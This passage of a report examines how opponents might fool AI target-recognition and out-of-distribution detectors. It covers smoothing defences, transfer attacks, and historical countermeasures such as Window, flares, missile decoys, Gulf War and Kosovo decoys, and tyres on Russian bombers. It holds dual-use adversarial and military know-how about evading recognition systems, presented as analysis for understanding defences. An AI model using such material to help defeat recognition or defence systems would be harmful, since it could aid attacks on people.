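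Mirzaei and colleagues offer a geometric argument for using varied outliers. Suppose familiar inputs all lie very close to one point, and unfamiliar ones will cluster at a distance $\alpha$ from it in a direction nobody knows in advance. If the sample outliers form a single cluster at that distance, the best classifier draws a flat boundary halfway towards them and accepts everything on the near side as familiar. This includes all unfamiliar inputs in the opposite direction, so with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the error is 50%. If the sample outliers surround the point, the best boundary is a sphere of radius $\alpha/2$, and the error is zero. However, the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of outlier clusters, and surrounding a point is much harder in the thousands of dimensions of an image than in two.

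Smoothing works on a network that is already trained. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make several copies of each image, add random noise to each copy and compute a familiarity score for each. Their method, ROSS, combines the median score $S_{\text{med}}$ with the typical spread around it, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$:

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

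Here $S_{95}$ is the score that 95% of familiar images exceed, and $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the size of the bonus for stability. The bonus is there because a familiar image should keep its score under noise better than an unfamiliar one. If $S_{95} = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an image with a median of 0.9 scores 1.2 when its spread is 0.05 and 0.93 when its spread is 0.5. An image with a median of 0.4, which is below $S_{95}$, scores 0.4 however stable it is.

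Against the strongest hostile inputs, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, ROSS raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.038 to 0.527, which is only about as good as guessing. The FPR@95 was still 90%, so a system using this score would accept nine in ten of the hostile unfamiliar images. The best version of ROSS reached an AUROC of 0.588.

More noise gives more protection but also blurs clean images. With the least noise, one version scored 0.912 on clean images and 0.189 on the strongest hostile ones. The setting that Stoica and colleagues chose gave 0.847 and 0.543. With the most noise, the scores were 0.588 and 0.505, and the gap was small mainly because the detector no longer detected much even in clean images.

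### How much the opponent knows

Most of these scores are for an opponent who knows the network completely. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has a separate dimension for the attacker's knowledge, and Vassilev's slides list three levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

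The middle level covers very different situations. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the measurements taken from each input, the learning method, and the values the network learned. Someone who guesses the gaps in a training set has partial knowledge of the data and perhaps no knowledge of the other three parts. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) subdivides knowledge of the training data by whether the attacker knows all, some or none of the examples. It notes that private or scarce data can limit what an attacker learns.

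An opponent without access to the target network can build a stand-in, find inputs that fool it and hope that they also fool the real system. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by making adversarial inputs on one defended network, ATD, and running them through another, HALO. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, although ATD also had some extra images. A version of HALO scored 0.857 on clean images, 0.679 when the altered unfamiliar images targeted HALO itself and 0.783 when they targeted ATD. The attack made on ATD therefore lowered HALO's score by about two-fifths as much as the direct attack. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the proportion was just over a fifth.

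This is close to a test of an attacker who knows the training data but not the network, and it suggests that knowing the data alone helps much less than full access. However, both networks had been trained to resist hostile inputs, and ordinary networks might be easier to fool this way.

Stoica and colleagues report that opponents without inside knowledge could not reliably lower the ROSS score without making changes much larger than the usual limit.

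### Knowing only some of the training data

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) considered earlier tests unrealistic because they usually gave the attacker exactly the victim's training data. They trained pairs of networks, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and varied the shares of training images and classes that the two had in common. They measured success by how much the victim's accuracy dropped. The attacker could not see the victim's responses and had only one attempt.

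The table gives the correlation between success and the shared portion of the data for four image collections, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line rise and −1 a perfect straight-line fall. If knowing more of the data always helped, success would rise steadily with the shared portion.

| Collection | Success and shared images | Success and shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |
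| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |

On three collections, the attack tended to succeed more often when the networks shared more images, but on the fourth it tended to succeed less often. Richards and colleagues could not explain the pattern. On the two larger collections, results also varied more between runs when the networks shared fewer classes, so an attacker with poor knowledge would have more difficulty predicting the outcome. A modified attack removed most of the effect of shared classes, and its success rate rose more consistently with the number of shared images. An attacker using it could estimate a minimum success rate in advance.

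Training on hostile inputs, the usual defence, sometimes backfired. When the two networks shared few classes, training both this way lowered the victim's accuracy under attack by up to 5.9 percentage points on Mini-ImageNet. Richards and colleagues suggest that such training fits the victim to attacks based on its own data, leaving it less prepared for attacks based on other data.

A correlation measures how consistently success rises, but not by how much. The "no shared images" condition also gave the attacker more knowledge than its name suggests, because the attacker's images still came from the same collection as the victim's, with the same kind of camera work and the same labelling. An army that has never seen its enemy's imagery would know less than this attacker did.

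The dissertation *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021) concludes that an attacker does not necessarily need even access to the training distribution to make inputs that fool another network. These inputs could reliably produce a particular wrong label, which spoofing requires. The chapters on these attacks use photographs, while the chapters on radar target recognition are about making systems more reliable.

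Engineered changes can work without access to the training distribution because different networks learn some of the same weaknesses. An opponent who relies on a gap in the training data, however, needs that gap to exist. The dissertation therefore weakens the case for secrecy as a general defence against hostile inputs, but it does not show that an opponent would succeed by guessing which vehicles or angles are missing.

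### What American officials said

The claim that an adversary who knows a dataset can find its gaps comes mostly from expert opinion. Brian Sadler, the Army Research Laboratory scientist whose warning Breaking Defense reported, said that an adversary with access to a system's training data can work out the system's likely blind spots. Todd Myers, who led automation at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), expected a smart adversary to study closely what the United States was doing.

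The reporter drew the link between these points, reasoning that many datasets are widely shared because good data are scarce. Frincke's remarks partly contradict this. She said that her agency borrowed algorithms from outside quite freely but that sharing data was harder because the data were so valuable. An outsider might therefore know roughly which network design an agency uses but little about the images used to train it.

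These people were well placed and their reasoning is sensible, but none of them gave a measurement. Sadler was also describing someone who has the data, a much stronger position than having to guess what is in it. The statements, which are several years old, are good evidence that officials took the problem seriously but weak evidence of how often an opponent would succeed.

### From altered pixels to physical objects

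In the digital experiments, the researcher sets every pixel and delivers the image to the network exactly as designed, which the owner of a vehicle cannot do. In one of the HALO tests, the opponent had no inside knowledge but could try 1,000 changes per image while watching the detector's output. This lowered the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.784, about the same as the stand-in network did. Even with this many tries and perfect feedback, the drop was well under half of that achieved with full access.

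On a battlefield, a sensor may see an object only once, from an angle the object's owner did not choose. In radar, a change of a few degrees can alter the brightest echoes, so an appearance that fools the system from one direction may not fool it from another. The owner also gets little feedback. If nobody fires at a vehicle, its owner cannot tell whether the software missed it, an analyst dismissed it or the other side was short of missiles.

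The comparison also partly favours the opponent, because the digital tests allow only tiny changes, while a physical object can look completely different from anything in the training data. The size of the change matters a great deal. In the tests by Stoica and colleagues, the AUROC of the highest softmax percentage fell from 0.578 when hostile changes to unfamiliar images were a quarter of the maximum size to 0.038 at the maximum. An opponent using real objects can vary them far more but with much less precision, so the digital scores are neither an upper nor a lower limit on what such an opponent could do.

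### What secrecy protects

Keeping the training data secret probably helps, mainly by making the outcome harder to predict. An opponent who must commit to hundreds of dummies before seeing any result has reason to consider the worst case as well as the average. In the earlier example of a detector with four uneven miss rates, an opponent who guessed confidently but wrongly did worse than one who chose at random.

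Keeping the network secret may matter more than keeping the training images secret. In the HALO tests, an opponent who had the training images but not the network did less than half of the possible damage. A captured weapon might contain the network, and guarding the training images would not make up for that loss.

Some gaps are also easy to guess without seeing the data. No army has many pictures of an enemy vehicle that has never appeared in public, and the vehicle's owner knows this. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding gaps that the developers missed.

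Frequent retraining can make an opponent's knowledge out of date. Frincke said that the NSA let analysts confirm or correct a system's output so that it kept improving. But new data close a gap only if they cover it. In the radar experiments, extra images at a depression angle of 15° did not help at 60°, so an opponent who had guessed two years earlier that the system was weak at steep angles would still have been right.

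### The missing comparison

None of these experiments measures how much a guess about the training data helps an opponent who uses real objects. A test of this would need one recognition system and several teams with the same budget and the same stock of objects. One team would receive an accurate description of the training set, another a plausible but wrong one, and a third nothing. The sensor's operators would choose the viewing angles, and the researchers would count successful evasion and spoofing separately for each team. If armed forces have run such a trial, they would have good reasons not to publish it.

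Such an experiment would be expensive. If uninformed choices succeed 30% of the time and half-correct guesses 50%, as in the earlier example, researchers would need roughly 93 independent attempts per team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The teams would need many different dummy designs, because copies of one design would all succeed or fail for much the same reason. Ideally, they would also test more than one recognition system, since the effect of partial knowledge changed direction between image collections in the tests by Richards and colleagues.

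## The historical record of countermeasures against radar and other sensors

The history of warfare is a rough substitute for the trial that nobody has published. Armed forces have tried to mislead each other's sensors since radar was new, and historians have sometimes been able to count the results from both sides' records. Those opponents had limited knowledge and could not see the other side's screens, so they resemble a real adversary more closely than anyone in the digital experiments does. But the historical record has no control group, and it mostly shows how people read sensors, since a radar operator or pilot usually did the recognising that software is now meant to do.

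### Why both sides held back Window

Window was the British code name for bundles of metallised paper strips dropped by bombers. The strips reflected radar, so an operator saw a mass of echoes with the real aircraft somewhere among them. They affected both the ground-based Würzburg radar, which directed German guns, searchlights and fighters, and the airborne Lichtenstein radar, which guided night fighter crews over the last stretch to a bomber.

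The Royal Air Force could have used Window more than a year before it did. According to the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the Chiefs of Staff approved it in April 1942. They withdrew their permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also affect airborne radar, so British night fighters would suffer if German bombers copied it.

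The British did not keep Window secret well. It became common gossip in the air force and even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. By October 1942 British scientific intelligence was certain, correctly, that the Germans understood the principle. *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by the RAF officer O'Dell, recounts that Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, was horrified by the results of German experiments in 1942. He banned further work, even on a defence, in case the British, who already knew the principle, heard of it.

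The case for withholding Window weakened as the German bomber force shrank. Sir Charles Portal, the British air chief, estimated in July 1943 that Window might have saved 230 British bombers since the start of April, while German use of it might have saved 16 German ones. There were also practical obstacles. In April 1943 a conference learned that factories were making too little Window, and in the wrong size, and the Chiefs of Staff then wanted to wait until the invasion of Sicily was under way. But Webster and Frankland blame the sixteen-month delay mainly on fear of retaliation, and call it the German bomber force's last successful bluff.

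Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, later wrote that he had urged the use of Window for many months (reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*). But Webster and Frankland found that his deputy did not press for it at a crucial meeting in November 1942, and they consider Harris's apparent indifference at the time hard to explain.

### How losses changed

Bomber Command first dropped Window on the night of 24 July 1943, when it sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg and lost 12. British listeners heard confusion among the German controllers, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly.

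The table shows the share of bombers lost over the next eight months. The figures up to September 1943 come from Webster and Frankland, and the later ones from O'Dell.

| Operation | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy attacks on Hamburg before Window | 6.1% |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Peenemünde, 17 August | 6.7% |
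| Berlin, three attacks, 23 August to 3 September | 7.2% |
| All raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Leipzig, 19 February 1944 | 9.5% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 11.9% |

On the first night, losses over Hamburg were about three-quarters lower than before. A staff calculation from the time, which Webster and Frankland reproduce, overstated the effect. It put the number of aircraft Window saved that night at 78, but the loss rates in the same calculation imply about 36.

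The later rows make the recovery look faster than it was, because the targets changed. Peenemünde was a deep raid in bright moonlight, which suited the night fighters, and Berlin had very heavy defences. Averages over many targets give a little fairer comparison. Bomber Command lost 4.7% of its aircraft per operation in the Battle of the Ruhr, just before Window, and 4.1% in the 33 major attacks on Germany between late July and mid-November. The usual tour was then thirty operations, so the change would raise a crew's chance of completing a tour of such operations from about 24% to 28%.

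Even this comparison could be wrong in either direction. Many of the later targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr, which would exaggerate the benefit of Window. But losses had been climbing, and Webster and Frankland expected them to climb further without Window, in which case the averages understate its benefit.

Mosquito light bombers are close to a comparison group, because they flew widely spread out and outside the main stream, where Window could not protect them. Their loss rate rose after July while the heavy bombers' rate fell. Webster and Frankland take this as a sign that Window was working, but it is a weak sign, since only 13 of 819 Mosquito sorties ended in a loss.

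### How the German defences recovered

The quickest German response needed no new equipment. Radar operators could no longer pick out single bombers, but the cloud of echoes still showed where the group was. By the second Hamburg raid, three nights after the first, ground controllers were broadcasting the course and height of the whole stream instead of guiding each fighter to one aircraft, and pilots searched for the bombers by eye. On the night of the third raid, they probably made nearly a hundred interceptions.

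Other changes took longer. The Luftwaffe sent single-engined fighters over the burning cities, with some early success, but lost many in landing accidents. Twin-engined fighters began to join the bomber stream along its route, a tactic they first used in strength over Peenemünde. A new airborne radar, SN-2, worked on frequencies that Window did not affect, and most German night fighters carried it by early 1944. German receivers also tracked signals from the bombers' navigation and warning radars, which British crews tended to leave on for the whole flight.

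The Germans mostly found the bombers by other means instead of learning to tell strips from aircraft. This is an early example of how combining sensors can help a defender.

Window kept much of its value against the Würzburg, the radar it was designed for. The glossary of *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists a modification that German engineers made to the radar to reduce Window's effect, but the losses of 24 March 1944 suggest that radar-guided guns still did far better without Window. Strong winds scattered both the strips and the bombers that night, and O'Dell attributes 50 of the 72 losses to those guns.

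How long the advantage lasted therefore depends on which defence is considered. It began to shrink against German night fighters within three days and had largely gone in about six months, while some of it remained against guns eight months later.

Weather makes it harder to isolate the effect of countermeasures on these loss rates. Violent thunderstorms covered the route on the last Hamburg raid, so the 4.0% lost that night may include aircraft brought down by the storms rather than by German defences. The following winter, bad weather grounded many night fighters on four of the nine raids in which losses stayed below 5%, so countermeasures alone do not explain those low figures. The clear sky over Nuremberg must also account for part of the 11.9% lost on that raid.

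O'Dell argues that electronic warfare was the most important single factor in the night campaign, and that British jamming and deception regained the advantage from April 1944. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the invasion of France and German fuel shortages. The back-and-forth between the two sides is well documented. Alfred Price, an RAF aircrew officer, wrote a history of it, and his publisher, Pen & Sword, describes the struggle as a "continual series of thrusts, parries and counter-thrusts".

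### Flares and heat-seeking missiles

Heat-seeking missiles and flares have gone through several such rounds, and in this case later sensors could tell the decoy from the aircraft. The first heat seekers, which entered service in the 1950s, steered towards a strong source of heat, which was usually an engine but could also be the sun or a flare burning behind the aircraft.

Designers responded by building seekers that checked more features of a heat source. Some compared heat at different wavelengths, since early flares and engines did not radiate in the same proportions. Others used the source's motion, and the most recent ones form a rough picture of the target. Each improvement made older flares less useful, but flare makers adapted too, so some flares still worked. Old missiles also stayed in service for decades, so a flare that failed against the newest seeker might still work against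 most of the seekers a pilot was likely to meet.

A seeker that rejects flares relies on its designers' idea of what a flare looks like, which comes from the flares they have. John Manclark, who in the 1980s commanded the US Air Force squadron that flew Soviet fighters, later recalled tests of an American missile designed to reject flares. It ignored American flares but steered toward Soviet ones, which looked different. This is one man's recollection and includes no figures, but it closely matches what happened to photograph detectors trained on sample outliers.

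### Fixed rules and learned ones

An early heat seeker and a neural network can fail in the same way, by relying on a shortcut. The seeker used heat to identify an engine, much as a network might use a proving ground's soil to identify a tank. The flare test suggests that engineers can also create this problem when they write a rule by hand from a narrow set of examples.

Radars and neural networks differ most in how they are repaired. SN-2 was a new radar that the Luftwaffe had to build and install in hundreds of aircraft. Developers can retrain a network much faster once they have labelled examples of whatever fooled it. But retraining carries more risk than a change of radar frequency of damaging something that used to work. Outlier exposure, for example, lowered accuracy on known objects in changed conditions.

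Fixed-rule sensors and large neural networks also differ in how predictable their errors are. An engineer can write down a fixed rule, and so can an enemy who captures the device. In May 1943 a Luftwaffe crew defected to Scotland with a Lichtenstein radar, and examining it was enough to confirm that Window would work. Nobody can write down a large network's rule so compactly. This makes an outsider's guess less reliable, but the owner may also not know about a weakness until an object happens to expose it.

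Window is a poor analogy for a gap in training data in one respect. It buried the real echoes, so the operator's screen no longer held enough information to pick out a bomber. Better training would not have helped the operator much, and more training data would not help a network given the same picture. When the problem is a gap in training data, the sensor may still record the object clearly.

### Warheads and decoys in space

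Missile defence is closer to the problem of stored examples, but the contest between attacker and defender has never taken place there. A warhead on its way from North Korea to the continental United States would coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Light objects follow the same path as heavy ones in a near-vacuum, so air resistance would not separate them until the last minute or so of flight, and an interceptor has to pick out the warhead before then.

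Specialists call this discrimination. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, wrote a classified study of it in 2010, and the Federation of American Scientists published the summary. JASON's definition covers deliberate decoys and also the spent booster stages and fuel tanks that accompany any launch, whether or not the attacker is trying to create clutter.

The public dispute took shape around *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a report by eleven scientists on the national missile defence that the United States was then planning. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the report with MIT's Security Studies Program, said it concluded that the system would be ineffective against even limited attacks from countries new to long-range missiles.

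Critics objected that Sessler and colleagues had assumed any country able to build a nuclear-armed long-range missile could also easily design, test and deploy the countermeasures, an assumption that set no upper limit on the attacker's skill. The objection is fair in principle, because a decoy that works in theory may fail to deploy. But the US intelligence community had reached a view similar to that of Sessler and colleagues in 1999, when it assessed that such countries would probably have developed countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles.

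The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reviewed the system that the United States built. It has 44 interceptors, each of which releases a "kill vehicle" that is supposed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle compares its heat sensor's readings with a small stored library of information about the warhead's expected appearance. The study concludes that telling warheads from decoys remains an unsolved problem.

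An attacker could try to exploit the stored information in two ways. The more familiar is spoofing, in which a decoy is made to look like a warhead. The other is a form of evasion known as anti-simulation, in which the real warhead is made to look like a decoy, or the appearance of every object is varied so that none stands out. Anti-simulation is a problem for a system built around expected appearances, because knowing what a warhead normally looks like is no longer enough to identify the real one.

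If the defence cannot tell the objects apart, it can shoot at all of them until it runs out of interceptors. The American Physical Society says the operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out. At that rate, 44 interceptors, at about $70 million each, would cover eight to eleven objects. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* makes the same point about the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, in which costs favoured an attacker who could add cheap warheads or decoys.

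Flight tests have not settled the matter. The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and the study's publication. Some tests included decoys, but the testers made these much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference, so those tests used familiar examples. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) likewise found no realistic decoys in any test through 2018.

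More realistic tests would be expensive, since each test costs $200 million to $300 million. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, also regards testing as a way to show potential adversaries what the system can do, and a public failure would make it look less capable.

Officials read the evidence more favourably. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) reported that an earlier version of the society's study, released in 2022, judged the defences unlikely to become reliable within 15 years. The Missile Defense Agency disagreed, according to *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022). The 2025 study quotes the Pentagon's test office as saying that the system has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles "employing simple countermeasures".

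The two sides disagree less than they seem to. According to the 2025 study, the system may have some capability against one or a few missiles with simple countermeasures. The two sides disagree about how far beyond "simple" a country such as North Korea could go, and the evidence on that is thin. Details of North Korea's countermeasures are not public, and the study's estimates of what is possible rest on physics and on related technology that North Korea has shown in missile tests. Lookalike decoys might also need flight tests before an attacker could trust them, according to the study, so the attacker may also be unsure whether they would work.

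The critical studies are not independent. Steve Fetter, a physicist and policy scholar, worked on both the 2000 report and the 2025 study, and Laura Grego, a co-chair of the 2025 study, was affiliated with MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Their agreement over 25 years is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. This matters little for their narrower claim that nobody has demonstrated discrimination against realistic decoys, because the public test record supports it. *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a talk on the latest plans to expand the system, repeats that the system has yet to show reliable defence against a realistic threat.

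### Decoys and mistakes on the ground

Attackers have often believed they hit far more than they did, and decoys are only one reason. In 1941 German decoy fires drew up to 69% of British bombs on particular raids, according to O'Dell. But many of those bombs would have missed anyway, since on moonless nights that June and July fewer than 7% of crews came within five miles of their targets.

The record of the 1991 Gulf War presents the same difficulty. According to the US Department of Defense (1996), Iraq fired 40 Scud missiles at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia. Many came from mobile launchers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* reports that coalition aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. During the war, American commanders announced that they had knocked out 16 mobile launchers, and aircrews reported strikes on about 100.

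The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the US Air Force's post-war study directed by Eliot Cohen, reached a much lower figure. According to the US Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, the survey found that most and possibly all of the 100 reported strikes involved decoys, other vehicles or other objects with "Scud-like signatures". United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Iraq denied losing any, and Time reported that a Pentagon spokesman conceded the damage was "less than we previously thought".

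The survey groups decoys with ordinary trucks and anything else that looked like a target from the air. Bombing a dummy launcher is a similar error to bombing a fuel tanker, but only the dummy was meant to deceive the pilot. The finding is therefore good evidence that recognition failed badly, but it can't show much about how well Iraq's decoys worked.

The hunt may still have reduced Scud launches, even though a launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, which left aircraft about 78 square miles to search. Iraq launched about five Scuds a day in the first ten days and about one a day for the remaining 33, a drop the Department of Defense attributes to the intensity of the search. That is plausible even if no launcher was hit, since crews in hiding cannot fire. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, as commandos reportedly found preparations for a final salvo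 of up to 29.

The argument over Kosovo is better documented. NATO bombed Yugoslav forces there for 78 days in 1999, and a team of investigators went there afterwards to examine the results. The table compares four sets of figures.

| | US claims after the war | NATO's assessment, September 1999 | Wrecks that NATO found | Yugoslav army's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 26 (14 tanks, 12 guns) | 7 |
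| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 | 3 |

The American claims appear in Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report*, NATO's figures in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, and the Yugoslav figures in The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo*. If NATO's investigators identified the 14 wrecks correctly, the Yugoslav figure for tanks was too low. The *Independent*'s reporter had found that figure hard to dispute after touring 400 miles of the bombed areas and seeing no damaged military vehicles except a few trucks and a jeep. Searches on the ground can miss real losses, so they can be as unreliable as pilots' claims.

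The Independent also reported how NATO sorted 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO confirmed 26 from wrecks and another 67 from several sources, discarded 19 as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and attributed 9 to decoys. Decoys therefore account for at least 5% of the claims. If every unconfirmed strike had also hit a decoy, the share would be 38%. The published figures don't allow a much narrower range, and even this one assumes that the 67 strikes were correctly confirmed.

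People argued about those 67. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported on an internal US Air Force document that it said had been suppressed. *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) recounts that the document listed 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed". Air & Space Forces Magazine replied in *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* that the document was a working draft of one part of the assessment, using data from July 1999. The magazine's *True Blue* defended the final method as honest and detailed.

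The dispute was partly about what to count. *Newsweek*'s figure of 14 tanks matches the number of tank wrecks NATO found. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that armies remove damaged equipment for repair or spare parts, so a missing wreck proves little. That is true, but it also makes the higher figure difficult to check. A critic alleged in a letter to *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the team had built a case for only 77 tank kills and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat hits as separate kills.

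Decoys were certainly in use. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) reported seeing more of them as the war went on, and a Yugoslav official told the *Independent* that troops had replaced missile batteries with mock-ups. Neither account gives a rate, and the people who report strikes have a stake in that figure. R. V. Jones, who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, recalled in a lecture printed by the Royal Air Force Historical Society (1987) that operational branches sometimes found intelligence assessments of their success unpalatably low.

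### Cost and adaptation time

A force that cannot recognise targets reliably can use up many sorties and munitions, whether or not decoys caused the problem. The Scud hunt took about 29 sorties for every missile that Iraq fired. In Kosovo, by the critic's figures, NATO used 956 munitions against tanks, or about 37 for each wreck of a tank or self-propelled gun that it later found. Real losses may have been higher, and some of those munitions missed, so neither ratio measures the effort spent on each decoy. The ratios do show how quickly that effort grows when a force cannot tell what it has hit and has to keep attacking. Cheap decoy drones have revived this problem since 2024.

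Adaptation times varied widely even within one war. Bomber Command began to use Gee, a radio navigation aid, in March 1942, and German jamming had impaired it over occupied Europe by August. Oboe, a more accurate bombing aid, lasted from December 1942 until January 1944, when the Germans recovered a set from a crashed Mosquito. They were jamming it within a week, and O'Dell reports that the share of hits fell from 90% to less than 25%. The British had expected this and immediately brought in versions on other wavelengths. They kept the old signal running as a decoy, and the Germans went on jamming it for more than six months.

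These navigation aids show how much depends on preparation, although they were not false targets. Oboe's successor was ready, so the setback was short. In 1942 the British also had a jammer ready for the radio beams that guided German bombers, but Jones recalled that they failed to use it for the first fortnight of a series of raids on English cities. Once they did, the share of German bombs on target fell from about 50% to 13%. Göring's ban on research prevented the Germans from preparing for Window, and British caution delayed its use for sixteen months. Some of the longest delays came from people deciding what to do, and faster retraining would not shorten those.

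The Germans also adapted quickly to Window because its effect was obvious. Their screens filled with echoes on the first night, and by the second they knew the cause. A recognition system that labels a launcher as a truck, or a dummy as a tank, gives its owner no such warning. In Iraq and Kosovo, the size of the error became clear only after the fighting, when investigators could inspect what was on the ground.

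## Reports from the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is more relevant to this topic than earlier wars because some of the drones and missiles used there carry recognition software, and both sides know it. Since 2023, reporters have described tyres on bombers, striped trucks and roadside mannequins, often saying they are meant to confuse AI.

A report from either war may establish very little. A photograph can show that somebody put tyres on a bomber, but the reason has to come from the people who did it or, failing that, be inferred from timing and appearance. Showing that the tyres worked requires evidence that a weapon failed to recognise the bomber and some reason to attribute the failure to the tyres. Neither side has much interest in publishing such evidence. The table shows how much the evidence establishes for each measure.

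| Measure | Evidence of use | Evidence of an aim at recognition software | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian aircraft | Satellite images, strike footage | Inference, plus remarks by a US official | None published |
| New paint on Black Sea Fleet warships | Sightings | Inference | None published |
| Striped Russian trucks | Photographs | Statements by Russian bloggers | Opposing opinions, no figures |
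| Russian dummy soldiers | Photographs and video | Inference | None published |
| Russian dummy launcher | Video | None; reportedly aimed at human operators | Ukrainians saw through it |
| Russian decoy drones | Mass use since 2024 | Aimed at air defences in general | Reported drain on interceptors, no count |
| US decoys over Iran | Wreckage | Aimed at air defences in general | Unknown |

### Tyres on bombers

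In late August 2023 the defence news site TWZ noticed odd coverings on two bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Sharper satellite images then showed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers, according to TWZ's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*.

The site argues, mainly from the timing, that the tyres were there to confuse missiles. Drones had already attacked Engels-2 repeatedly, but the tyres appeared only just after news that Ukraine had modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told TWZ that this missile flies to a set location by satellite navigation, then uses a heat-imaging sensor to look for a target that matches a stored picture. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match, so a bomber that no longer resembles its picture might survive.

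The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The modified Neptune reportedly had a range of about 250 miles, so it could not have reached Engels-2 without further changes. Ukraine also had British and French missiles with similar sensors, but it was not allowed to fire them into Russia. The Russians may have been preparing early.

Other observers explained the tyres differently. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance believed they were meant to protect against drones, but did not know if they would have any effect. Francisco Serra-Martins, whose company makes drones that Ukraine has used, thought they might make the aircraft less visible to heat sensors, though infrared cameras would still detect the planes. Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones* reports both views. According to Ukranews' *Russians trying to keep their bombers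 safe from drones in strange way*, a Ukrainian analyst known as Tatarigami took the tyres for cheap armour because on one bomber they lay right above the fuel tank. These explanations can all be partly true, since a crew may put tyres on a bomber for several reasons at once.

The best-known evidence for the recognition theory came a year later, in September 2024, from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. She said at a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" telling that the object is a plane. TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took her remark as confirmation of what the Russians intended, and later articles have repeated that interpretation.

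The remarks that TWZ quotes describe how vision models behave and don't address Russian orders. They suggest that American specialists had seen the effect or considered it well established, but Moore gave no figures and named no weapon that had missed. Her main concern was how quickly a model could be fixed. She wanted ordinary users to be able to label new images and have a model retrained, because if that takes six months, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

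If a network has learned to recognise bombers only from images of bare aircraft, its training data has a gap for bombers covered in tyres. A missile that compares the scene with stored images instead of using a learned rule has a similar weakness, because its reference library may not include that version of the aircraft.

### The strike on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, launched from trucks it had smuggled into Russia. One of the bases was Olenya, in the Arctic, where satellite images had shown tyres laid on Tu-95MS bombers in autumn 2024, according to DroneXL (2024). The SSU says it hit 41 aircraft. Meduza's *The impact of Spiderweb* (2025), an early independent count based on videos and satellite images, found that at least ten bombers were hit.

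Drones targeted some aircraft despite the tyres on their wings. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) describes drones targeting an An-12 cargo plane that had tyres on its wings. It also describes drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance aircraft, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags. The video feeds cut out when the drones arrived, so the footage does not show what happened to the A-50s.

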